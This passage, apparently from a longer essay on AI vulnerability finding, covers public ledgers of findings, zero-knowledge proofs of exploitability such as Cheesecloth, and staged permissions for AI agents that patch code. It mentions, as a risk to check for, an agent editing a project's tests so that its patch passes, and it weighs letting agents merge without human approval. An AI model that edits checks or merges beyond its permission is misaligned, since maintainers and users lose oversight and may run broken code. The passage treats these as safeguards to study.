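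Anthropic publishes such a ledger for its vulnerability findings, with 7,349 entries on 2 November. Before Anthropic reports a finding, the entry shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity rating after notifying the maintainers, and adds the project name and bug type only when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the entry stays in the ledger and is marked as withdrawn, so Anthropic can't quietly remove its mistakes.

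The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. To show that a finding existed on a certain day, an outsider would need a copy of the ledger that someone else had saved by then. A commitment also provides no evidence that the finding is true, since a finder can commit to an invented overflow as easily as to a real one.

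A zero-knowledge proof can show that a claim is true while the PoC stays secret. In the notation of the differential test, the finder proves that it knows an *x* for which *O*(*U*, *x*) = 1. Both sides first agree on the build and on the rule that the PoC breaks. Software then translates a run of the program into a very large set of equations, with the bytes of the PoC among the unknowns. The equations have a solution only if some input breaks the rule. The finder commits to a solution, and the other side checks it with random challenges that a false solution would almost certainly fail. The finder masks its answers so that they don't reveal the solution.

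*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents zero-knowledge proofs of a memory error in an old version of FFmpeg and of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read the memory of servers using OpenSSL. *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, 2023) does the same for compiled programs on a small processor common in embedded devices, using exploits from a hacking exercise. These were known flaws or exercises, and proving that a program ran in a certain way takes far more computation than running it.

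A zero-knowledge proof still reveals which program is vulnerable and which rule the PoC breaks. *Cheesecloth* also discloses some information about which parts of the code run, to keep the proof manageable. If Madhavapeddy is right about clues, a capable agent could use all of this to narrow its search. A proof would be pointless for `read_name`, since anyone who knows that the function has an overflow can write the PoC in a minute. It makes more sense for a flaw like the one in FFmpeg's H.264 decoder, which takes a frame with 65,536 slices to trigger. Even then, the maintainers will usually want the PoC itself so they can fix the flaw and test the patch. A zero-knowledge proof is most useful for convincing people who don't need to fix anything, or a vendor that won't otherwise take the claim seriously.

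### From a tested patch to a merged one

Permission to change code has several stages. An agent that edits its own copy of a project can do little harm, and a bad proposal mostly wastes a reviewer's time. Merging the change makes it part of the software that other people will run. Before that, a project should check that:

- the PoC and variants of it cause no fault in a clean build with the patch;
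- the project's tests pass, and the agent has not edited them;
- ordinary inputs produce the same results as before, or someone can explain each difference;
- the change addresses the cause the agent described and doesn't remove a feature;
- a reviewer other than the agent has looked for new vulnerabilities in the changed lines.

Automated tools can do most of this work, but they can't be the only safeguard, because even patches that passed every check in PatchBench sometimes fixed only part of the vulnerability's cause.

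The case for letting agents merge patches without approval is that people are too slow. Most vulnerabilities Anthropic has reported are still unpatched, and some may be open to attack. But a wrong patch can be worse than a late one, because the project closes the report, users believe they are safe, and the published change shows attackers where to look. A project with good tests might reasonably let an agent merge into a development branch that isn't used for releases, where one command can undo a mistake.

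Humans should still approve decisions that depend on something other than the code. Somebody has to decide whether a server should reject a 40-letter name, shorten it or make room for it. Somebody also has to choose when to publish the patch, because publication starts a race between users who install it and attackers who study it. Installing the patch on a live server requires the operator's consent, since even a correct patch can interrupt a service or conflict with local settings. The maintainer who approved the merge can't give that consent for other people's servers.
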